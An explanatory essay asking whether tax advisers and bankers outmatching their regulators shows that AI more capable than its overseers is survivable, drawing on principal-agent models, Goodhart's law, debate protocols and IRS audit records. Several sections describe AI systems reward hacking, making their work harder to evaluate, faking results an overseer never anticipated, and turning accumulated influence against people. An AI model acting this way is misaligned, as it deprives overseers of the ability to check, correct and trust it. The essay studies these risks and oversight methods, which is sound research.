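# How far tax lawyers and bankers outmatch their regulators, compared with the gap expected between AI and its overseers

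## The argument from tax lawyers and bankers, and what a capability gap is

Governments write tax laws and banking regulations, and private firms hire specialists to find the cheapest way to comply. These specialists are often more skilled than the officials who check their work. A tax adviser may spend a whole career on a narrow area of law that an inspector deals with only occasionally, and a bank's risk modellers know their models better than a supervisor who reviews them from outside. Societies have long tolerated this imbalance.

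It interests researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. An AI system trained to score well on some measure can do so without achieving what the measure was meant to track, and once the system is more capable than the people checking its work, they may not notice. Some people infer from tax and banking that humans could live with that too. Whether they are right depends on how far tax lawyers and bankers outmatch their regulators, and on whether the gap between AI and its overseers is similar in size.

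In this comparison, a *gamer* is a person, firm or AI system that satisfies the letter of a rule or measure while defeating its purpose. An *overseer* is whoever must detect and correct this: a tax authority, a bank supervisor, or a person or AI supervising another AI.

### How people game tax and banking rules

*Tackling tax avoidance* (2012), from the British tax authority HMRC, defines tax avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. It differs from tax planning, such as saving in a tax-exempt account, which Parliament meant people to do, and from tax evasion, such as concealing income, which can be a crime. British employers, for instance, used to pay bonuses in gold bars to avoid the tax and social-security contributions due on cash wages. When the government barred one asset, they moved to another, and HMRC's guidance page *EIM12000* mentions fine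 wines, platinum sponge and oriental carpets. By December 2004 employers had moved on to shares and share options. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, tax was at risk on up to £2 billion of bonuses that year.

A tax shelter is an avoidance scheme that advisers design once and sell to many taxpayers. Tax Policy Associates (2023), a British non-profit, analysed a small one in which a company pays £10,000 for "advertising" and £8,000 of that comes back on a Visa card. The remaining £2,000 is in effect the fee for avoiding £4,400 of tax. Tax Policy Associates doubted that the scheme worked.

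Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule while its substance stays the same. Banks, for example, must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The first Basel accord, an international agreement of 1988, set how much capital they needed. A bank that promised to lend a company $100 million at any time in the next two years had to hold $4 million of capital against the promise while the loan was undrawn, but it needed none if the promise lasted only 364 days. Banks therefore made 364-day promises and renewed them every year.

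Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a stake in the score. Bruce Schneier's essay *Hacking the Tax Code* gives an example, though Schneier does not name the law. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and to switch on the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. This was cheating, well past anything a tax lawyer would call avoidance, but Goodhart's law still applies because the test had tracked pollution on the road until a carmaker optimised for it.

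### The argument in steps

The case for calm runs as follows.

1. Tax advisers and bankers are more skilled than the officials who oversee them.
2. They optimise hard against written rules, with a great deal of money at stake.
3. The damage has nevertheless been tolerable.
4. So a gamer more capable than its overseer need not mean catastrophe, and this could hold for AI as well.

Critics dispute the third step itself. HMRC put avoidance at only about 1% of the tax due in Britain in 2012, but Schneier cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in 2017. Neither figure includes whatever banks added to the 2008 financial crisis by gaming capital rules.

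The conclusion is modest, since it is worded as "need not" and one example of an overmatched overseer who copes is enough to support it. A stronger conclusion, such as that we should expect gaming by AI to be tolerable, also requires the premise that damage does not rise steeply as the gap widens, which none of the first three steps establishes. An inspector may cope with a cleverer adviser because the adviser is only somewhat cleverer, because courts back the inspector, or because the adviser fears prison. These reasons apply to AI to very different degrees.

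Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Facebook, made a version of this argument around 2019 in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.) LeCun argued that societies have used laws to correct bad objectives for millennia, including those of "super-human" entities such as corporations and governments, although with these it "occasionally fails". He expected machines to be easier to govern than companies because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

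Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the opposite view of the risk from LeCun, picked up an example LeCun had offered. Facebook had once selected content to maximise clicks and later dropped that target. LeCun thought this showed that institutions notice a bad measure and replace it, while Russell thought it showed that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system reaching billions. Both readings fit the facts. They differ over the response lag, which is the time between the first use of a loophole and the rule or ruling that closes it, and a lag of some years was survivable for a news feed.

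Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, raised the harder problem that a system might surpass people in ways that prevent them from setting its objective at all. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set it. Perhaps they could, but that would no longer fit the tax analogy, which is relevant because the inspector is weaker than the adviser.

### Whether the case for AI risk proves too much

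Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, tested the standard argument for AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". The original argument is that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that systems so much more capable than people will then take control of the future. Most of the argument still holds for corporations. They pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would want. A firm told to maximise revenue may benefit its owners for a while and then harm everyone else. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual. Yet people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence, so the argument seems to prove too much.

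Grace anticipated the objection that corporations are safe because they consist of humans who rein them in, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. She replied that the argument about AI must then mention those features and show that AI lacks them. This puts the burden of proof on people who argue that AI is dangerous, but she did not offer it as proof of safety, and the same essay ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. (The economist Robin Hanson reached a more sceptical conclusion from the theory of hired agents in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*.) Grace's premise about corporations is also open to some doubt, since the English East India Company ended up ruling much of India.

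Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replies in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel, because they consist of people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World", a large crowd voting on each move, and won. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee. Companies also can't think faster than their staff, because adding people does not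 speed up reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

The people inside a company also restrain it. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of personal liability, and the gains would mostly go to others. The company faces governments and rival firms whose people think as fast and as well as its own. A superintelligent AI, as Yudkowsky imagines it, would have no such limits. It could think much faster than people, run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, improve itself, and use tactics that no human has thought of.

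Much of Yudkowsky's list describes a machine that did not exist when he wrote, and the list doesn't show how far any actual system has those properties. But he does answer Grace in the form she asked for, by naming the features that make the difference.

His games fit the tax profession less well. Crowds are at a disadvantage in chess because they can play only one move at a time, but many people can search for loopholes at once. Schneier describes thousands of attorneys and accountants going over every line of the tax code, and only one of them has to find the loophole. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the profession as a whole may already be superhuman at *searching* the law, even if each scheme it produces is the work of a few clever people. Tax is therefore a better precedent for AI than corporate strategy, at least in this respect.

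### Skill, speed and scale

"More capable" can therefore mean several things, and an argument can easily switch from one meaning to another. A capability gap is how far a gamer exceeds its overseer in skill, speed or scale, each stated separately. Skill is the quality of the best work a party can produce, speed is how long it takes to produce it, and scale is how many workers or copies can produce it at once. An adviser is ahead in skill if no inspector could see through its scheme. It is ahead in speed if inspectors understand each scheme but a new one appears before they have closed the last, and in scale if they could deal with any ten schemes but receive ten thousand.

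Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes nearly the same distinctions with its "speed", "collective" and "quality" superintelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory site, places corporations closest to the collective kind. Schneier's list of four dimensions adds the scope of what AI can attack.

How quickly an overseer responds depends a lot on who has to act. The American tax law of 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, so taxpayers tried to avoid the cap by paying their 2018 bills early. The Internal Revenue Service ruled on this before the end of 2017 and mostly disallowed it. The same law also taxed military families' death benefits as earned income. Everyone agreed that this was a mistake, but only Congress could correct it, and it had not done so when Schneier wrote.

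Some tasks also limit how large a lead in skill can be. Grace uses "headroom" to mean how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful child can play it perfectly. Contests against an opponent tend to have plenty, because one side can nearly always find a way to play better than the other, though neither may gain if both improve together. Nobody has measured the headroom in tax avoidance.

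Skill is the hardest of the three to observe, and pay, the usual proxy, is a poor measure of it. Firms pay advisers for the tax they save and the clients they bring in, while governments pay inspectors on a public salary scale, so an inspector who joins a firm can earn more without becoming more skilled. High fees do not guarantee good work either. In one case that HMRC won at the Court of Appeal in 2012, the taxpayer had spent more than £200,000 on a scheme that failed.

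Headcount measures scale. It says something about skill only where work divides well, and Kasparov's game shows what can happen where it does not.

Win rates may be the most misleading measure, although they look more promising. Taxpayers won seven of the 38 British avoidance cases that reached the Upper Tribunal or a higher court between June 2012 and May 2016, according to Tax Journal (2016). *Tax Journal* attributes HMRC's success to a judiciary that had spent three decades working out how to deal with avoidance and a public that had lost patience with it, so the result is weak evidence that HMRC's lawyers were far better than the advisers. The sample also leaves out cases that the parties settled and schemes that HMRC never found, and the undetected schemes might be the most skilful.

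### What a rating can express

Chess has a better measure than any of these. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that gives each player a number and adjusts it after every game, so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often the stronger one wins. With the gap in rating points, the stronger player's chance is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-gap/400))

For a gap of 400 the exponent is -1, so P = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The formula gives these values for other gaps:

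| Gap in points | Odds on the stronger player | Stronger player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

(Strictly, P is an average score, because chess players count a draw as half a win.) Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, while the percentage barely changes once it is close to 100. Grace puts the distance between the best and worst human chess players at roughly 2,000 points. At that distance the weaker player could expect to win about one game in 100,000, which is a reason to doubt the common remark that all humans have much the same ability.

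Those 100,000 games are unnecessary because gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, the formula puts A 400 above C. This assumes that ability lies along a single line. The assumption fails when styles beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. It could also fail in tax regulation, where an inspector might be excellent at dealing with offshore trusts but unable to deal with derivatives.

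Outside games, it is harder to define a win. Court results don't depend only on the relative skill of HMRC and tax advisers, yet the rating formula turns HMRC's 31 victories and seven defeats into a lead of about 260 points over the advisers it is supposed to be struggling against. A researcher can do better by designing a contest, for example by planting known schemes in a pile of tax returns and counting how many an inspector catches. The resulting rating applies only to that contest and time limit. If the inspector had an hour for each return instead of a minute, the gap would probably shrink even though nobody's skill had changed, so a rating that seems to measure skill can also measure speed.

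A rating gap leaves out how many schemes are tried and how much money is at stake. If the overseer is rated 400 points higher and stops 91% of schemes, a gamer who tries twenty independent schemes still has about an 85% chance (1 - 0.91^20) of getting at least one through. In 2011 HMRC won a Supreme Court case over Tower MCashback, a scheme in which investors used money borrowed on artificial terms to claim more tax relief than they had put in. The ruling protected about £1.8 billion, but a rating would count that case and a dispute over £4,400 and a Visa card as one game each.

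## What theory says about overseeing someone more capable

In economic theory, a *principal*, such as an employer or an investor, gives a task to a better-informed *agent* and cannot see everything the agent knows or does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of this arrangement into three parts in 1976. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on showing good faith, and some value is still lost because the agent makes different decisions than the principal would have. Agency rent is what the agent gains at the principal's expense because the principal cannot fully observe or control the agent.

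*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. If the miner's pay doesn't depend on the result, he has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. If she pays him $100 for a good find, he works hard and her expected profit rises to about $1,433.

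Working hard raises the miner's expected bonus by a third of $100, or about $33. Suppose that is the least he would accept for working hard, so a bonus below $100 would not motivate him. He then expects about $67 for work he would have done for $33, and the difference is his agency rent. If the owner could watch him, she could pay him $33 for working hard and keep the rest. A more intelligent miner would earn the same rent, because this one already picks the better of his two options.

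### Hanson's heir and the deposed kings

Robin Hanson relies on this feature of the theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems get ever better at hitting easily measured targets, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, while people gradually lose control over where society is going. Hanson agreed that AI systems could earn rents, but he expected the rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that if AI did twice as much for people, they would lose about twice as much to it and still come out ahead. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the gains, and Hanson knew of nothing in the economic literature to suggest that they would.

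Economists do know of many things that make agents harder to manage. Hanson's list includes hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not on it. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who never make a mistake in reasoning, and they still tend to find modest rents. (Some of the list could apply to AI anyway. Copies of one system might coordinate very easily, so AI could be hard to manage on Hanson's own terms without being clever at all.)

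Hanson then asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to run the estate or the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse as the available advisers get smarter, and Hanson suspected the child does better. He thought anyone who believes AI is different needs to argue for it.

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) with examples of real young monarchs. The protector of Edward V of England deposed him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest, though he was in his twenties by then. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places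 where courts work and somebody punishes the worst behaviour. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the disputed assumption that institutions or rivals can restrain AI.

A commenter objected that a list of deposed kings is a badly biased sample. Testing whether a gap in wisdom matters would require comparing how often advisers overthrow child kings with how often they overthrow adult ones. Equal rates would be some evidence for Hanson. Nobody in the discussion had the rates, and they would be hard to interpret, since a child king often has a regent who already holds the powers of the crown. Armstrong said he had mentioned the kings mainly as a kind of failure that economists rarely include. Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question, because smarter agents might do better on average while the rare bad one did far more damage.

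The heir also doesn't correspond well to a tax inspector. A tax adviser is the client's agent, and the client usually gains from having a cleverer one. The tax authority loses, and it neither chose nor pays the adviser.

Hanson later said that economists had modelled principals of limited rationality with perfectly rational agents and had not found large extra rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, Hanson replied with a search for academic papers on the subject and then with three specific papers. In all three, the principal was at least as rational as the agent. The commenter searched further and found no model of the kind Hanson had described.

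### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature more thoroughly in 2020 and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They found two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. (Hanson had counted 234,000 papers on principals and agents.) Economists mostly study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes, so the scarcity of papers on smarter agents is weak evidence about whether such agents are dangerous.

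Carlier and Davidson found another gap in the models, which nearly always assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take. In the gold mine example, the owner knows that the miner can work or idle, and she knows the odds for each. Suppose he can also fake a good find at no cost, and this has never occurred to her. He idles, reports gold every time and collects the $100 bonus. The mine yields $1,000 on average when he idles, so she is left with $900, which is less than if she had offered no bonus. The original model leaves out this possibility. Economists have built a few models in which the principal is unaware of some actions, but Carlier and Davidson found that the results follow almost directly from whatever the modeller assumes about the overlooked action.

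A standard textbook assumes that courts will perfectly enforce any lawful contract. That is reasonable for a contract with a miner, but less so for one with an AI system that no court or police force could restrain. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would stop using AI if they could not hold it to its terms, though one reader doubted that people would notice soon enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rejects incentive pay, the usual remedy for wayward managers, as useless on AI agents. Carlier and Davidson thought a modeller could replace wages with something an AI system needs, such as computing power.

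Rents may be the wrong thing to measure, because an agent can harm the principal without extracting any. An agent who buys a gun with honest wages and shoots the principal, for example, has extracted no rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect AI systems to earn unusually high rents. They could earn ordinary ones, build up wealth and influence, and later use these against people.

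Hanson complained that one can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that if real agents often surprised their principals, economists would have modelled it by now. That is a fair reply to a blanket dismissal, but tax avoidance consists largely of actions the legislature did not think of, so the standard principal-agent models leave out most of what matters here. Their conclusions also change a good deal with small changes in the set-up. They are therefore poor evidence either way about whether AI will be manageable.

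### Newer models with a stronger agent

Economists have since made some progress. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study an agent who knows of more possible actions than the principal does. The agent can benefit from keeping her unaware of some of them, because she then grants him higher rents. Hanson had asked someone to show this effect, though nothing catastrophic follows from it. Auster and Pavoni find that when the two can renegotiate later, she accepts many of his proposals and both benefit. Other economists still assume that the principal knows more. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), for instance, the principal knows how the world works and the agent has a different model of it.

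Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat the agent's capability as a variable. In their model, an AI agent divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluator scores. The agent gives weight λ to the score and the remaining 1 − λ to what the principal wants. An unscored aspect with true importance w therefore counts for only (1 − λ)w in the agent's choices, and it gets too little effort whenever λ is above zero. Wang and Huang prove this result, but it does not imply that capability is harmful, because a more capable agent has more effort to spend on every aspect.

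Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability the agent benefits from making its work harder to evaluate, and that more capability could then leave the principal worse off. They give only a partial proof. They also model capability as an amount of effort, which is closer to scale than to skill.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats people and AI as two sides in a bargain. Suppose the AI does not care about people, and people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A bargain can then leave both sides better off only if the AI would lose more than 20% of its output by doing without people. If the AI needs nothing from them, people can still secure that 20% by threat, but only if they could destroy more than 20% of the AI's output.

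The condition for trade depends on leverage, not on how capable the AI is. This is closer to Hanson's view than one might expect from the paper's title. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become less dependent on people and harder to hurt as it becomes more capable. That hasn't happened with brilliant tax advisers, who still need clients, courts that recognise their contracts and permission to practise.

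### How a weak judge can check a strong expert

Computer science has a more encouraging result. Suppose a colour-blind man has two pens he cannot tell apart, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she can see the colours, she is right every time. If she is bluffing, she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be almost certain that the pens differ, even though he cannot see the difference himself.

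In an interactive proof, a *verifier* with modest abilities questions a *prover* with unlimited ones. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, a very large class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. A computer working alone might need an astronomical amount of time to answer them, but with the prover's help the verifier needs only a reasonable amount.

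In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two strong AI systems debate each other, with a person as judge.

1. Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
4. One side's win is the other's loss, and training teaches each system to win.

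The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows why that might be so. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26, and Bob asks her for separate counts of 1 to 50 and 51 to 100. Her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is false. She says 15 and 11, and Bob challenges the 11, which should be 10. Alice then has to split that range too, and after at most seven rounds her lie is about a single number. The judge can catch it without counting the primes. If Alice ends up claiming that 91 is prime, for example, the judge only has to see that 91 = 7 × 13. For a range up to a billion, 30 rounds are enough.

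With enough rounds and perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. A judge who checks a single expert's answer without an opponent can answer only questions in the smaller class NP, where each answer comes with a proof that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because a human judge is not an algorithm and trained systems do not play perfectly.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, while two automated players saw all of it. When the six pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That rate fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The players knew more than the judge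 but did not necessarily reason better, so the experiment tested a gap in information. Later researchers have tried debate with language models.

In the prime-counting game, Bob must know which of Alice's figures is false, and for large numbers this could take an enormous calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debate protocols in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against a liar with vastly more. A liar can also build an argument so long and complicated that the honest side has no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, to work by Beth Barnes and Christiano. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a further protocol in 2025 to avoid it.

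### Why tax disputes are not like this

A tax case looks a little like a debate. Lawyers for the taxpayer and the tax authority argue before a judge who may know less about the scheme than either of them. The two sides are often fairly well matched, which debate also needs. The judge in a debate can be far weaker than both debaters, as long as the honest debater can keep up with the dishonest one.

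Tax law fails the other conditions more clearly. Debate needs a precise question, such as whether 91 is prime, and a settled rule for judging the last step. Whether Parliament intended a certain result is often not a precise question, and judges have changed their approach to avoidance over the decades. Many schemes also contain no lie for an opponent to find. The employers who paid bonuses in gold bars really did buy gold and hand it over. Someone who examined the scheme one step at a time might find nothing wrong, because the objection is to the steps taken together.

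Honest play is not always feasible either. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a tax authority has the same problem with a scheme it has not discovered. Lawyers may also offer a court one argument and a fallback, and the same freedom helped the liar in the digit experiment.

The result weakens a common argument for alarm, since an overseer can catch a much more skilled party gaming the rules. But it does not explain how tax authorities cope, and it helps with overseeing AI mainly on tasks whose answers someone can check in small steps.

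### How many loopholes stay open

Even an overseer who could win every debate might have too many debates to judge. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has worried about this for years. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he counts a tax loophole as a kind of hack, meaning something a system allows but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted. Until recently, only people could find new hacks, and they had limited time and feared punishment and damage to their reputations.

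Schneier expects AI to change the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of hacking. Creative work that now takes months or years could take hours or seconds, and an AI that has found a hack could exploit it very widely. By scope he means that society will hand AI systems more decisions, and more important ones, so each hack of those systems will do more damage. Sophistication, which is roughly what skill means here, could rise because an AI system can keep track of more variables than a person. It might find schemes more complex than the "Double Dutch Irish Sandwich", which Apple and Google used to avoid American tax by combining Irish law, Dutch law and a tax haven.

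In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), Schneier wrote that the Internal Revenue Service could not deal with even dozens of newly discovered loopholes, let alone thousands. That is a judgement and not a measurement, but simple arithmetic shows what it depends on. On average, over a long period,

open loopholes = discovery rate × response lag

The same formula gives the number of people in a queue from how often they arrive and how long they wait. The figures below are invented for illustration.

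| Loopholes found per year | Time to close each one | Open at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 500 |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 30 |

If AI finds loopholes a hundred times faster, the government has to close them a hundred times faster to stay where it was, so a three-year lag would have to shrink to about 11 days. Actual lags run from days, as with the prepaid property taxes of 2017, to decades. The table may understate the problem, because it assumes that the lag stays the same as the work piles up. If AI finds 1,000 loopholes a year and a legislature can close only 50, the backlog grows by 950 a year and the lag keeps getting longer.

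The damage would probably grow more slowly than the number of loopholes found. People are likely to find many of the most valuable loopholes first, and another scheme is worth nothing to a company that has already avoided all of its tax.

A stronger objection is that a fixed body of law may contain a limited number of loopholes. Suppose it contains 600, and each takes three years to close once found. If searchers find ten a year, the search lasts 60 years, with about 30 loopholes open at a time. If they find 1,000 a year, the search ends in about seven months, and all 600 are open at once for more than two years. Each loophole is open for three years in both cases, so the faster search brings the harm forward without adding to the total. That might still be serious, since a treasury that can cope with 30 open loopholes may not cope with 600. A more skilful searcher would also add to the total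 by finding some loopholes that people would never have found.

But legislatures keep passing new laws, and each new rule can interact with every existing one. If there are already a thousand rules, one more adds a thousand new pairs that could interact. Closing one loophole can also push people to another, as when employers switched from gold to fine wine. Loopholes kept accumulating in SocioHack, an experiment in which AI systems looked for them. In the long run, AI cannot find loopholes faster than lawmakers create them. If lawmakers create 20 a year and take three years to close each one, about 60 will be open however fast AI searches. For the 3,000 in the table to persist, lawmakers would have to create a thousand a year.

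Governments can use AI to search too. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), Schneier reports that Mozilla used an AI model to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them for good. Legislators could test a tax bill the same way before passing it, so Schneier expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, after a dangerous period in which people use AI to search all the old laws for loopholes. But Mozilla can repair its own software in days, while changing a tax code usually takes years and gives lobbyists time to object. The carried-interest loophole, which lets fund managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income, is still open even though everyone involved has known about it for decades and several American administrations have tried to close it.

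## Tax records: how far advisers outmatch the tax authority

Congress could close the carried-interest loophole whenever it chose, so tax inspectors are not to blame for it. Other schemes work only if the tax authority misses them or loses the argument in court. Public records on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) show roughly how often that happens, and whether the cause is the skill of advisers or a shortage of inspectors.

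### What lawyers' fees show

Law firms usually keep their hourly rates confidential, but American bankruptcy courts make them disclose those rates. Davis Polk billed $1,410 an hour for a lawyer two years out of law school in the Spirit Airlines bankruptcy, according to Above the Law's *Two Years Out of Law School and Billing 1410 Hr* (2026). ION Analytics' *Debtor lead counsel rates rise 8% YoY in 1Q26* gives an average hourly rate of $1,481 for the lead lawyers of bankrupt companies in early 2026, and a rate of $3,050 for one partner at Latham & Watkins. These are rates for bankruptcy work, but the same firms also sell tax advice.

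The IRS pays its staff on the federal civil-service scale, where senior specialists are mostly at grades 13 to 15. If a senior revenue agent (an IRS auditor) earns an illustrative $150,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, that comes to $75 an hour. The beginner at Davis Polk would then cost 19 times as much per hour.

This comparison is unfair because a billing rate also covers the firm's offices, support staff and profits. Comparing earnings is fairer. Partners at large American firms earned just over $1.5 million on average in 2025, ten times the assumed salary, according to Law360's *Pay Up, Hours Down For BigLaw Partners*. That average covers all areas of law.

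Neither ratio measures skill. A lawyer two years out of law school is probably worse at tax than a senior agent, let alone 19 times better. Between that beginner and the $3,050 partner, the rate only doubles, though the difference in skill must be large. Rates also move for reasons unrelated to skill. Susman Godfrey, a firm of trial lawyers, raised the rate for its two most expensive partners from $3,000 to $4,000 in a single year, as Bloomberg Law's *Susman to Charge $4,000 an Hour for Top Partners* (2026) reports, and they can't have become a third better at their jobs. (One of them said that they do most of their work for fixed or contingency fees anyway.)

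A tenfold difference in pay does mean that private firms can hire almost anyone they want from the government. The law firm Proskauer, for example, has published an analysis of tax-shelter penalties by a lawyer who had recently worked on the same questions for the IRS's chief counsel. Low pay has more effect on how long the government keeps its best people than on how good they are while they work there.

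### Fifty-four audits

The most useful records concern partnerships. An American partnership usually pays no income tax. It passes profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. A partner may itself be a partnership, which adds another layer. The number of large partnerships with 20 or more layers rose from 36 in 2002 to more than 6,000 in 2019, nearly a third of all large partnerships, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some partnerships own one another in a circle, so income returns to the partnership where it started.

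GAO counted 20,052 large partnerships for tax year 2019, with average assets of $818 million. The IRS audited 54 of them.

Later figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) uses a much looser definition of a large partnership, so its figures can't be joined to the earlier ones in a single series.

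| | GAO | TIGTA |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "large" | at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners | at least $10 million in assets |
| Earlier year | 7,865 partnerships in 2007, 1.4% audited | 140,577 in 2011, 2.7% audited |
| Later year | 20,052 in 2019, 0.3% audited | 334,686 in 2023, under 0.1% audited |

TIGTA's percentages imply about 3,800 audits for 2011 and fewer than 335 for 2023. The 2023 number may still rise, because the IRS generally has three years to examine a return.

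According to GAO, the number of large partnerships grew two and a half times between 2007 and 2019 while the number of audits halved. IRS officials blamed the budget, and the agency's examination and collection staff shrank by 30% over the period. But officials had also chosen to spend auditors' time on wealthy individuals and particular tax issues instead.

The IRS could have audited far more large partnerships, without any new technique, if it had made them a priority. Auditors recorded an average of 345 hours per audit, so 54 audits took about 18,600 hours, or a year's work for nine people. At that rate, auditing all 20,052 large partnerships would take about 3,500 people, and auditing a tenth of them would take 350, compared with the nearly 30,000 people the IRS had in examination and collection in 2019. GAO's hours exclude the time spent choosing which returns to audit, and more thorough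 audits would take longer.

Congress gave the IRS money in 2022, including $45.6 billion for enforcement. The IRS planned to raise the audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets to 1% by tax year 2026. Congress has since taken back $41.8 billion of the enforcement money.

The IRS lost about 30% of its employees between January 2025 and January 2026, mostly through programmes that encouraged them to resign or retire. About a third of the revenue agents left, according to TIGTA's *Status of the IRS's Workforce as of January 2026* (2026). The unit responsible for partnerships and similar businesses had 1,079 employees and lost more than a fifth of them during 2025.

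These departures reduced the agency's expertise as well as its size. Many of those who left had worked at the IRS for at least 11 years, and 40% of all staff aged 55 or over left. The agency also assigned 1,173 of its remaining employees to taxpayer services for the 2026 filing season, as telephone staff or managers. More than half were in grades 13 to 15, while telephone staff are normally in grades 5 to 9. TIGTA warned that the IRS could not easily replace the expertise it had lost.

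### When an audit finds nothing

Almost 81% of audits of large partnerships for tax years 2010 to 2018 ended with no change to the return. Advisers may have outmatched the auditors, but there are other possible explanations.

One possibility is that the partnerships had complied with the law. Good advisers prevent mistakes, and they may also find legal arrangements that Congress would dislike. Any auditor, however skilful, would have to accept such a return.

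Another is that the IRS audits the wrong partnerships. GAO found that the IRS had built its statistical models for choosing returns without representative samples and on untested assumptions. One model flags unusual returns, but the research that IRS officials cited to support it suggests that partnerships copy peers who have cut their tax by breaking the rules. Once enough partnerships use the same trick, it is no longer unusual and the model may miss it. The IRS has since used machine learning to help choose 82 returns from the largest partnerships, but most of those audits were still open in December 2025.

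The remaining explanation is that the return was wrong but the auditor could not show it. IRS staff in all four of GAO's discussion groups complained about how complicated partnerships are. TIGTA reports that some auditors consulted IRS specialists late or not at all, which suggests that the IRS sometimes had the necessary skill but did not apply it to the case.

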